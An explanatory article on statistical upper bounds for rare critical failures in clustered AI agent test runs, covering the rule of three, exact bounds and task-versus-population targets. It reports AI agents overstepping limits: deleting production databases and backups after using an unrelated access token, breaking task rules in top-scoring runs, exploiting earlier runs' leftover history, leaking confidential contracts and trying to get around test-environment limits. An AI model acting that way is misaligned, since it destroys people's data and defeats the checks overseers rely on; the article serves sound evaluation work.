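# Upper confidence bounds for critical failures never observed in clustered AI agent trials

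## Zero failures in a set of agent runs

An upper confidence bound for a failure never seen in testing estimates the highest rate at which it could still occur, based on the number of trials without it. Such bounds matter most for failures so serious that even a low rate is too high. Developers of AI agents need them when they run an agent hundreds or thousands of times before release, see no critical failure, and have to judge how much risk remains. The bound is easy to calculate if the runs are independent, but they rarely are, because testers tend to run a small number of tasks many times, and runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

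### What testers run and what they record

An AI agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that provides the model's inputs and tools and controls when it continues. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) argue in *Identical Runs, Different Results* that testers should evaluate the model and harness together, since the same model can perform quite differently in another harness.

A task is one fixed problem, with its instructions, its environment (the files, databases and services the agent can reach) and its criteria for success. A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one task. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this a "trial". In each run the agent takes many actions, such as reading a file, executing a command or sending a request to another company's server. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected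 60,000 runs on software-repair tasks, in which the agents made 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run. One bad action is enough to ruin a run, but each run counts once, however many actions it contains.

A grader is the procedure that examines a finished run and records what happened. It can be a script, a second language model or a person. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. An agent can also report success after deleting a table, so a grader that checks for deleted data has to inspect the database itself.

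### Why the same agent behaves differently on the same task

A language model writes text in small units called tokens and normally draws each one at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same request produces the same text every time.

In practice, a model run at temperature zero can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which one model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. The texts differed because the server processes several users' requests together in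 a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. With routines whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Whether a chatbot writes Queens or New York City makes little difference, but a small change in wording can matter more for an agent, because it acts on its own text and its next step depends on everything it has written so far. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of one agent, again at temperature zero, on a task that involved the web framework Django. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then differed in a phrase in the model's reasoning. One run went straight to a particular file and inserted its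 patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole directory first and solved the task. Small differences in how quickly tools respond can add further variation. Scores can therefore vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

Rare behaviour is the strongest reason to repeat runs, because a few runs can easily miss it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six agent-model pairings 52 times each on a single machine-learning task, and ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data. At that rate, a set of three runs would show no violation about nine times in ten. The ten violations included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a tester who looked only at scores would have judged those seven to be the best work.

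### Critical failures, and why the definition comes first

A critical failure is an outcome that testers define, before testing, as serious enough that even a low rate matters. One example is deleting a production database, the live database that a company's service depends on. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a case from April 2026, in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours.

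Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* gives the founder's account of how the deletion happened. During a routine task, the agent encountered a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, which hosted the data. Railway's chief executive replied publicly that this should have been impossible: "We have evals for this." Evals are tests of the kind described here. The deletion went through despite Railway's evals, whatever they covered.

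Average scores are a poor way to detect rare critical failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. For that reason, they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and separately measure how often an agent violates a constraint (such as a ban on destructive operations) and how severe the violations are. For comparison, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

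Testers should define a critical failure before the first run, mostly because some cases are borderline. PocketOS, for example, eventually got its deleted data back. It is defensible either to count a deletion as critical or not to if the data return a day or two later, but a tester who decides after seeing the run already knows which choice keeps the failure count at zero. Wrong charges and refunds raise the same difficulty. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists them as the most common violation among the agents it covers, and they can range from a refund that is wrong by two dollars to one that is wrong by twenty thousand, so testers also need to decide in advance how large an error counts as critical.

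A single disputed run also matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark, where it would change the score over 1,000 runs by a tenth of a percentage point. When the count of critical failures is zero or one, the verdict on that run determines whether the testers have observed any.

A written rule makes such disputes easier to settle. In one borderline run, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the agent had trained a model to tell the evaluation data from the training data, then used the result to reweight its training examples. This looks suspicious, but their rule forbade the use of evaluation *labels* in training, and the agent had used none, so they counted the run as compliant and published the reason. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, followed a stricter procedure. The experimenters froze the pass rule, the tasks and the analysis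 script before the first job, and did not read the outcomes until the run had ended. They were testing whether a modified agent solves more tasks, but the same procedure can be used for other questions.

A definition fixed early can miss harms that the testers didn't anticipate. If they define database deletion as the critical failure and the agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the count stays at zero.

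### Forty tasks, 25 runs each

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a coding agent work on its live systems. It writes 40 maintenance tasks and builds a test copy of its systems, which it restores before every run. It defines a critical failure as any run in which the agent deletes production data that the task did not tell it to delete, with the copy standing in for production during the test. It then runs the agent 25 times on each task, 1,000 runs in all, and the grader records no critical failures. The number of tasks is realistic, since Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 as a good start for a new test suite.

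An all-zero record is a set of runs in which the grader recorded no critical failure. People reporting one can easily confuse four quantities.

| Quantity | Value in the example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed count | 0 | The 1,000 runs |
| Observed proportion | 0 of 1,000, or 0% | The 1,000 runs |
| Failure rate | Unknown | The probability that a run ends in a critical failure, averaged over a stated set or population of tasks |
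| Upper bound | Depends on the assumptions | How high the failure rate could plausibly be |

The count and the proportion describe runs that have already happened. The proportion is less informative, since 0 of 10 and 0 of 10,000 both come to 0%. The failure rate describes what the agent would do if the company kept running it, and nobody observes it directly. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) uses p_f for the probability of a failure and p̂_f for the fraction of failures in the sample. In everyday language, a statement like "The agent had a 0% failure rate in testing" reports the proportion but can be mistaken for a claim about the probability.

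An agent can have no critical failures in testing and still have a failure rate high enough to matter in use. An agent that causes a critical failure once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without one. If a company then used that agent for 100,000 similar runs, it should expect around 100 critical failures.

An upper bound here means a one-sided upper confidence bound on the failure rate. If the company repeated its whole test many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. For 1,000 independent runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%, roughly three divided by the number of runs. This is a limit rather than an estimate of how often the agent fails. The true rate may be far lower, and 1,000 runs are too few to distinguish a rate of one in ten thousand from one in ten million.

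### What a model of repeated runs assumes

Deriving an upper bound from a failure count requires a probability model. The simplest one assumes that every run has the same chance of a critical failure and that runs are independent, meaning the result of one run does not change the odds for any other.

Broadwater uses this statistical model for repeated answers by one language model to one prompt at one temperature. The assumptions are most believable there because only chance varies between repeats. Even at temperature zero, about 5.5% of answers were failures, though by a much broader definition than the one used here. The company's 25 runs of a single task might also satisfy the assumptions, with each run having that task's chance of failure.

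The 1,000 runs taken together are not independent, because tasks differ in difficulty and surely also in how much opportunity they give for disaster. An agent asked to clear out an old database could delete the live one by getting a single name wrong. An agent asked to correct a spelling mistake on a web page has almost no chance to do such damage. If one run of the clean-up task ended in a deletion, an engineer would worry about the other 24 runs of that task, and hardly at all about the spelling task. If the runs were independent, the deletion would be no reason to worry about either.

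Ordinary success rates show how inaccurate the coin model can be. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent that succeeded in 34.4% of its attempts. If each attempt had been an independent toss with that chance of success, the agent would have solved about 0.5% of the tasks in all five attempts and about 88% in at least one. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. The agent could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, so attempts at the same task tended to have the same result. Critical failures may cluster more or less strongly than ordinary successes and failures, but it would be odd if they did not cluster at all.

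A cluster is a group of observations that share a cause and so tend to fail together. In the example, there are 40 clusters, each made up of the 25 runs of one task. Some agent studies already measure sample size in clusters. For example, *CatchBench* (2026), a study of when an agent's failure becomes detectable, reports the size of one sample as 165 task clusters and computes its intervals from those.

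Runs can share causes other than the task. Anthropic warns that runs are not independent when they fail because of the same limit in the environment, such as too little memory. Leftover files can also make runs dependent. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the history left by earlier runs. When no failures have been recorded, the shared cause may be one that prevents them. If the connection to the test database is down for an afternoon, no run that afternoon can delete anything, and all of them are recorded as clean.

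The more alike the runs of one task are, the less evidence the 1,000 runs provide. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster. If the runs of a task always end the same way, the last 24 add nothing to the first, and the company has 40 pieces of evidence. If runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, it has the full 1,000.

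Before anyone at the company writes a number next to the zero, they have to answer three questions. How large could the failure rate be, given that 1,000 runs produced no critical failure? Would that upper limit hold only for these 40 tasks, or also for the wider range of work the agent would do with access to the live systems? And what must they assume about how alike the runs of one task are, and about whether the grader would have noticed a deletion?

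## The upper bound when runs are independent

Suppose the company's 1,000 runs are independent and each has the same probability, p, of ending in a critical failure. Neither assumption is quite true of 40 tasks run 25 times each, but they make the calculation short, and the corrections for clustering start from its result.

### Deriving the bound

A run ends without a critical failure with probability 1 − p. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so N runs all end without one with probability (1 − p)^N. For 20 runs, this probability is about 36% if the failure rate p is 5%, 12% if it is 10%, and 1% if it is 20%. The upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability is exactly 5%. The tester rules out any higher rate because it would produce a record with no critical failures less than 5% of the time.

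The algebra is short:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/N)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For 20 runs, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the bound is 13.9%. For 1,000 runs, 0.05^(1/1,000) is 0.9970, so the bound is 0.30%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small trials of new medical treatments, with any error probability α in place of 0.05.

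The rule of three is an approximation to this formula. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/N, or about 3/N. For 20 runs the approximation gives 15% and the exact bound is 13.9%. For 1,000 runs both give 0.30%. The approximation is always too high, which makes it conservative, but it is only unusable for very small samples, such as two runs, where it gives 150% and the exact bound is 78%.

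### Where the method comes from

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, published a method that works for any number of failures. They wrote that a single estimate "is of little use unless associated with a measure of its reliability". Their upper bound after x failures is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time. With x = 0, this becomes the formula above. With one failure in 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.47%. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial probabilities directly (the probabilities of each possible failure count in N independent trials) and the bound falls below the true rate at most 5% of the time.

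The rule of three entered medicine in 1983, when Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Eypasch and colleagues repeated the rule in a 1995 *BMJ* article, "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred," for surgeons who were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

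The 3 in 3/N is the negative natural logarithm of the error probability the tester allows, so a higher confidence level gives a larger constant.

| Limit | Error probability | Approximate bound | Bound for 1,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided 90% | 0.10 | 2.3/N | 0.23% |
| One-sided 95% | 0.05 | 3.0/N | 0.30% |
| Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | 0.025 | 3.7/N | 0.37% |
| One-sided 99% | 0.01 | 4.6/N | 0.46% |

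A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance that its upper limit is too low and another 2.5% chance that its lower limit is too high. After zero failures, the lower limit is 0, which cannot be too high, so the upper limit equals a one-sided 97.5% bound. For a critical failure, the only concern is whether the true rate exceeds the upper limit, so a one-sided bound is the natural choice.

People who cite the rule of three normally mean the one-sided 95% limit, but a "95% confidence interval" from a paper or a statistics program is more likely to end at 3.7/N. For zero events in 100 trials, McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, give an exact interval that ends at 3.62%, while the one-sided 95% bound is 2.95%. Cox (2008), in *binominal, excact?*, quotes a message to users of the statistics program Stata that mixes the two conventions. Its writer cites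 the rule of three, runs Stata on zero events in 1,000 and gets 3.7 per thousand, which Stata labels as a one-sided 97.5% limit. He calls this "close enough", but the difference would matter to a company that tolerates at most one critical failure in 300 runs. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it would accept the agent under the rule of three and reject it under Stata's limit.

Testers have to choose between the two-sided interval and the one-sided limit before they see the count. If they plan a two-sided interval but switch to the lower, one-sided limit when no failures appear, the resulting intervals miss the truth more than 5% of the time for some true rates. With 1,000 runs and a true rate of 0.32%, for example, they miss nearly 6% of the time. StatPages' *Exact Binomial and Poisson Confidence Intervals*, an online calculator, stopped making an adjustment of this kind in 2007 for this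 reason.

### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that, whatever the true failure rate is, at most 5% of repeated tests would give a bound below it. If the true rate is low enough, none would. For example, 1,000 runs cannot produce a bound lower than 0.30%, so the bound is always correct for an agent with a true rate of 0.1%.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below 0.30%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people commonly read confidence intervals in the second way. Suppose the company tested 1,000 different agents, with 1,000 runs each, and every agent had a true failure rate of 0.4%. About 18 agents would finish without a failure, and the company would wrongly give each of them a bound of 0.30%. The other 982 would fail at least once and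 get a correct bound of at least 0.47%. The procedure would be wrong in fewer than 2% of the tests, well within the 5% it allows, but it would be wrong for every agent that had no failures.

If the 1,000 agents instead had a true rate of 0.01%, about 905 would finish with no failures, and the bound would be correct for all of those. How far to trust the bound after a clean record therefore depends partly on what the agents were like before testing, which the calculation does not take into account. A Bayesian credible limit does give a probability for the rate itself, but it requires the tester to make an assumption about the agents first.

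The 95% describes the method used to calculate the bound, not the share of future runs that will be safe. If the true failure rate is no higher than a bound of 0.30%, at least 99.7% of future runs would be expected to end without a critical failure.

### Why the usual error bars have zero width

The usual error bars for a proportion come from the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal distribution. They extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed proportion p̂, where the standard error for N runs is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N). With no failures, p̂ is 0, so the standard error is also 0 and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even after only three runs.

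The formula uses the variation within the sample to estimate how much results vary, and an all-zero record has no variation. Bootstrap and cluster-robust standard errors are zero for the same reason. Bowyer and colleagues show real cases of this on a 20-question tool-use benchmark, where some intervals have zero width and others extend outside the possible range of 0 to 100%.

They recommend the Wilson interval, an approximation that still works when no failures are observed, over the exact interval, which they consider too wide in practice. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests language-model agents that operate computer networks by hiding malicious instructions in the data the agents read. With a policy gate in place to stop unsafe actions, it reports no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios and a Wilson upper limit of 1.58%. The exact two-sided limit would be 1.53%, so the choice of method makes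 little difference there.

The choice between Wilson and exact limits matters more for a one-sided bound. After zero failures in N runs, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is about 2.7/N, but an agent whose true failure rate is just above that limit would still have a 6.7% chance of producing no failures, which exceeds the nominal 5%. The exact bound keeps this chance to at most 5% and is just as easy to calculate when there are no failures. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) criticizes exact intervals overall but acknowledges that some regulators require them because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

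### The argument against reporting a rate of zero

The case against writing "failure rate: 0%" under the company's test has five premises.

1. The failure rate concerns future runs, and the record covers only past ones.
2. Many positive rates fit the record well. An agent with a failure rate of 0.01% would complete 1,000 independent runs without a failure 90% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.05% would do so 61% of the time.
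3. The runs therefore cannot distinguish these rates from zero. A clean record is certain if the rate is zero and 90% likely if it is 0.01%, so seeing one barely favours zero.
4. The testers have no other evidence that a critical failure is impossible.
5. The difference matters for the release decision, since even a rate of 0.01% means about ten deletions in 100,000 runs.

The testers can therefore report that they saw no failures in 1,000 runs and give the bound, but they should not report a rate of zero.

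Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a comparison like the one in the third premise for 520 test prompts. A model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time is only 23% less likely to complete the test with no harmful answers than a model that gives them half as often. The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. If the agent has no credentials that allow deletion, the company may have good reason to call the rate zero, but it should say that the reason is the missing credentials, which would be just as good a reason after ten runs.

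A reported 0% may not mean that there were no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits how AI developers report such results, points out that a percentage without a denominator or a rounding rule does not identify an exact count. For example, four failures in 1,000 runs is 0.4%, which becomes 0% when rounded to a whole number.

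### Two objections

The maximum-likelihood estimate of p, the value that makes the observed record most probable, is 0%, since (1 − p)^N is largest when p is 0. Other values can fit almost as well. A rate of 0.01%, for example, makes the company's record 90% as probable as a rate of zero does. The maximum-likelihood estimate is also zero after a single clean run, which is too little evidence to rely on.

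Someone who needs a single figure, for instance to rank several agents, can do better with 2/(5N), which Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. It approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error, and for 1,000 runs it is 0.04%. The maximum-likelihood estimate is still mathematically valid when the count is zero, although they claim it does not apply. But they are right that the risk of zero it gives is uninformative for people who have to make a decision.

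The other objection is that 3/N makes a harmless system look dangerous. Suppose an agent only corrects spelling and would never delete anything. After 1,000 clean runs its upper bound is 0.30%, which works out to 300 critical failures over 100,000 planned runs. That figure is valid as a worst case, but it would be wrong to expect anything like 300. After a clean record the bound depends only on the number of runs, so an agent that passed the same test by luck would also get 0.30%.

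The objection does apply to some uses of the bound. Quigley and colleagues describe an established medical procedure with a known complication rate of 0.1% and a new one that doctors have used 500 times without complications. The rule of three gives the new procedure an upper limit of 0.6%. Someone comparing the two numbers would think the new procedure was six times as risky, when its number is higher only because there is too little data. They also warn that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism.

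Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, likewise warn that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when they are used in later predictions or decisions. The bound is useful for checking an agent against a requirement, such as at most one critical failure in 300 runs, but it is the wrong number for forecasting how many failures to expect or for comparing the agent with a system whose failure rate is well known.

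### How many clean runs a target requires

Solving the same formula for N gives the number of clean runs needed to bring the bound down to a target rate p₀, which is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀), rounded up, or about 3/p₀.

| Target rate | Clean runs needed (95%, one-sided) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 |

When the target rate is high, the number of runs needed can be very small. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. To show with 90% confidence that an additional treatment brings the rate below 31%, researchers need only seven patients, provided that none of them loses hearing. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets it would take about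 three billion hours without such an error.

Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight existing sets of test prompts. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a target of 1%. The largest has 2,100, which gives an upper bound of 0.14% if no failures are observed, so none of the sets can reach 0.1%. These figures also treat the prompts as independent.

A test with exactly the required number of runs is hard to pass, even for an agent that meets the target. Suppose the company wants a bound of 0.1% and plans 2,995 runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the target, would complete them all without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a true rate of about 1 in 58,000. A company that expects its agent to meet the target but not to be that reliable can plan a longer test that allows one failure, which takes about 4,740 runs for the same bound.

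Some recent agent evaluations already use the exact bound. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control simulated robots, running each agent 10,000 times under each set of conditions. One agent never exceeded its safety limit under normal conditions, and the paper reports an upper bound of 0.0004, or 0.04%. The rule of three divides 3 by the number of runs, while this bound divides about 4.5. Their 90% confidence level would give 2.3 for a single bound, but they divided the 10% error allowance among nine sets of conditions so that all nine bounds would hold together. To keep the runs independent, they reset the simulator each time and drew a new starting state and new random disturbances.

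*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) uses a one-sided exact upper bound on the success rate of language-model agents that choose tools from a registry to which outsiders can add entries. In the two hardest tests, the bound was only about 20%. Each of the 1,000 trials started with a newly drawn user request and a newly generated sequence of added tools. The company in the example also has 1,000 runs, but they come from only 40 tasks, each run 25 times.

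## A fixed list of tasks or a sample from a wider population

The company's 1,000 runs come from only 40 tasks, and whether that matters depends on which failure rate it wants to bound. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the larger population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to failure rates. Target A is the average failure rate over exactly these 40 tasks. Target B is the average over a population of tasks from which the company drew the 40 independently. With no critical failures in 1,000 runs, the upper bound for Target A is 0.30%. The upper bound for Target B is 7.2%, unless the company can assume something about how similar runs of the same task are.

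### The average over these 40 tasks

Give each task its own failure rate, p₁ to p₄₀. Target A is the plain average of the 40 rates.

For this target, the runs are independent once the task is given. One deletion would still make an engineer worry about the other runs of that task, but only because it reveals something about the task's rate, which was the same all along. With the 40 rates fixed, the probability of the whole all-zero record is a product:

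(1 − p₁)^25 × (1 − p₂)^25 × … × (1 − p₄₀)^25

The upper bound is the largest average rate for which this product is still at least 5%. To find it, replace each rate by u_i = −ln(1 − p_i), which is almost the same number when p_i is small. The condition then becomes a limit on a sum:

25 × (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₄₀) ≤ −ln 0.05 = 2.996

The 40 values of u can therefore add up to at most 0.1198. Since p_i = 1 − e^(−u_i) is concave, each further increase in u_i adds less to p_i than the one before. Moving some of the total from a task with a high u to a task with a low u raises the average of the p_i, so the average is largest when all 40 values of u are equal, at 0.1198/40 = 0.0030. The average failure rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000), or 0.30%, the same as if the trials were not clustered.

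For a given average failure rate, differences between tasks can only make an all-zero record less likely. If the whole average of 0.30% came from one task, that task would fail in 12% of its runs, and the probability of an all-zero record would be 4.1% instead of 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same change of variable for tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task in several stages. A rule that accepts an agent after an all-zero record has to allow for the unsafe agent most likely to produce one, which for Target A is an agent with the same failure rate on every task.

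Mattner and Tasto (2014), in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities*, prove a more general result for independent trials with unequal probabilities. At 95% confidence, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound remains valid for the average failure rate except when all runs but one have failed. Some earlier papers had claimed it was always valid. The exception doesn't affect a company with zero failures or one failure, so the 0.47% bound for one failure also applies to the average rate. Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, give formulas for the tightest bounds of this kind at any confidence level.

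The result requires the same number of runs for every task. Suppose a fault left one of the 40 tasks with a single usable run while the other 39 had 25 each. That task could fail 95% of the time and still show no failures with a probability of 5%. Even if the other tasks never failed, the average failure rate over the 40 tasks would then be 2.4%, so the 24 missing runs would raise the bound from 0.30% to 2.4%.

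It also requires that the runs share no other cause. Suppose the agent deletes data only under one setting on the model provider's servers, the provider changes the setting from week to week, and the whole test falls within one week. If the dangerous setting is active with probability r, each run fails with probability r, but all 1,000 runs are clean with probability 1 − r, so the upper bound would be 95%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that a cap on the average success rate of each stage does not cap the risk of the whole task, using a similar example in which a single hidden variable decides the outcome of every attempt.

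With an average failure rate of 0.30%, one task could still have a much higher rate. The 25 clean runs of a single task give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. If one task failed at that rate and the other 39 never failed, the average would be 0.28%, within the bound for Target A. The 11.3% bound is therefore more relevant to a company that mostly wants the agent for database clean-ups. It applies to all 40 tasks at once, provided the company planned to make no claims about single tasks if any run failed. If even one task had a failure rate above 11.3%, the chance of no failures in the whole record would have been less than 5%.

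### The average over a population of tasks

Most companies care less about the 40 tasks they tested than about the tasks they will give the agent next. Suppose the company drew its 40 tasks independently and at random from all the maintenance jobs it might give the agent, and let π be the average failure rate over all of those possible jobs. The company may now see no failures either because the agent was lucky in its runs, as before, or because the draw missed the dangerous jobs.

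A task with failure rate p gives m clean runs with probability (1 − p)^m. This is never more than 1 − p, because multiplying by further numbers no greater than 1 cannot make the result larger. Averaged over the population, the probability that all 25 runs of a randomly drawn task are clean is therefore at most 1 − π. The 40 draws are independent, so the probability of the all-zero record is at most (1 − π)^40. Setting this equal to 5% gives

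π = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%

or about 3/40. It is the rule of three with the number of tasks in place of the number of runs.

The company can get the same number more simply by keeping only the first run of each task and discarding the other 24. That leaves 40 independent runs, each with failure probability π, and the ordinary exact bound for 40 runs without a critical failure is 7.2%. This argument doesn't depend on how the discarded runs relate to the first one, so the bound holds under any pattern of clustering within tasks, even if leftover files made all 25 runs of a task end the same way.

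The worst case is a population in which the agent always fails on a small share of the tasks and never fails on the rest. Only then is (1 − p)^m equal to 1 − p for every task. For example, in 7.2% of the company's jobs the live database and its test copy might have nearly identical names, and the agent might delete the wrong one every time. The chance that 40 random jobs include none of these is 5%, whether the company runs each job 25 times or 25,000 times. If the agent instead failed 10% of the time on 72% of the jobs, the average failure rate would be the same, but a clean record would be practically impossible, because the sample would include many such jobs and 25 runs of any one of them would include at least one failure 93% of the time.

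Agents sometimes behave in this all-or-nothing way. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 tasks in simulated email, chat, calendar and document services. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, running in Google's own harness, shared confidential contracts in all 10 runs where it was given written guides to the services. The last nine runs added little information to the first. For its confidence intervals, *CLAWSBENCH* resampled whole tasks rather than single runs. Other tasks in the same test had violation rates far from both 0% and 100%, so a real population is likely to be less extreme than the worst case. In that case, the bound for Target B depends on the correlation between runs of the same task.

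The two targets reward different test designs.

| Design | Target A: these tasks | Any single task | Target B: population, any clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 25 runs each | 0.30% | 11.3% | 7.2% |
| 40 tasks, 250 runs each | 0.03% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| 200 tasks, 5 runs each | 0.30% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 0.30% | 95% | 0.30% |

Running the same 40 tasks ten times as often cuts the bound for Target A to a tenth but doesn't change the worst-case bound for Target B. Running 1,000 tasks once each makes the two bounds equal, but the company then learns almost nothing about any particular task.

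Ordinary success rates follow the same pattern. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, with the tasks' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%. Its standard error was about 2 percentage points for a fixed list of tasks, where only the randomness of the attempts counts. If the 20 tasks were instead a sample from a population, the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure for the population. When they extended the simulation to 100 attempts per task, the estimate that assumed independence kept shrinking, while the population figure still reflected the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks.

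### Lists that nobody drew at random

In the example, the company's engineers wrote the 40 tasks themselves. This does not affect Target A, which needs no sampling. It is a serious problem for Target B, because the engineers did not draw the tasks from a wider population and nobody has said what that population is.

Published agent tests are often in the same position. In *ONE SUCCESS ISN'T RELIABILITY*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks in five business areas, such as retail and car insurance, and ran each task 20 times per model. They chose these areas because the work in them shares certain patterns, such as users leaving out information the agent needs. If an agent got through all 10,140 runs without a critical failure, the formulas would give an upper bound on its critical failure rate of 0.03% for the 507 tasks and 0.6% for a wider population. The second figure makes sense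 only for the population of tasks that the same designers might have written for the same five areas, and only if they wrote each task independently of the others.

A company can get a real population from its own records. For example, it could randomly select 40 of last year's maintenance tickets and build a test from each one. The bound of 7.2% would then apply to last year's tickets, though next year's may differ. Engineers may be tempted to skip any ticket that is hard to reproduce in a test copy and take the next one instead. If they do, the bound will apply only to tickets that are easy to reproduce. This matters because a job that touches several live systems at once is probably both hard to reproduce and unusually dangerous.

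Paraphrases are another hard case. Suppose the 40 tasks are eight scenarios, each worded five ways. The bound for Target A is still 0.30%, because that target covers only those 40 texts. For Target B, the company has made only eight independent draws, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. The five wordings show how the agent handles different phrasings of the same scenario, but an agent that always deletes the wrong database in a ninth scenario could still pass all 40 tasks.

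*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) covers the same structure in question-and-answer tests. The 2,500 questions in MGSM, a mathematics test, are 250 problems translated into several languages. When Miller treated the translations of each problem as one cluster, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. Clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

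Clusters are harder to identify among agent tasks than among translations. Two tasks with entirely different wording can both depend on whether the agent checks a database's name before deleting it. For that failure, they are closer to one independent draw than to two. A cautious tester would group such tasks and count the groups, though this requires a judgement about causes that nobody has yet observed.

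Testers choose some tasks because they look risky. Of the 44 tasks in CLAWSBENCH, 24 are safety tasks. Li, Choe and colleagues designed these to elicit violations, and they caution that rates on ordinary tasks could differ. Those rates would probably be lower. If so, a clean record on risky tasks is more reassuring than a clean record on typical ones, and an upper bound for the risky tasks also holds for ordinary tasks.

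That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the testers being right about where the danger lies, and their own results give some reason to doubt that. They designed the safety tasks around five kinds of unsafe behaviour. In 7,224 runs, one of the five never emerged as a distinct pattern, while four patterns they had not designed for did, including attempts to get around the limits of the test environment. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database was also doing a routine task.

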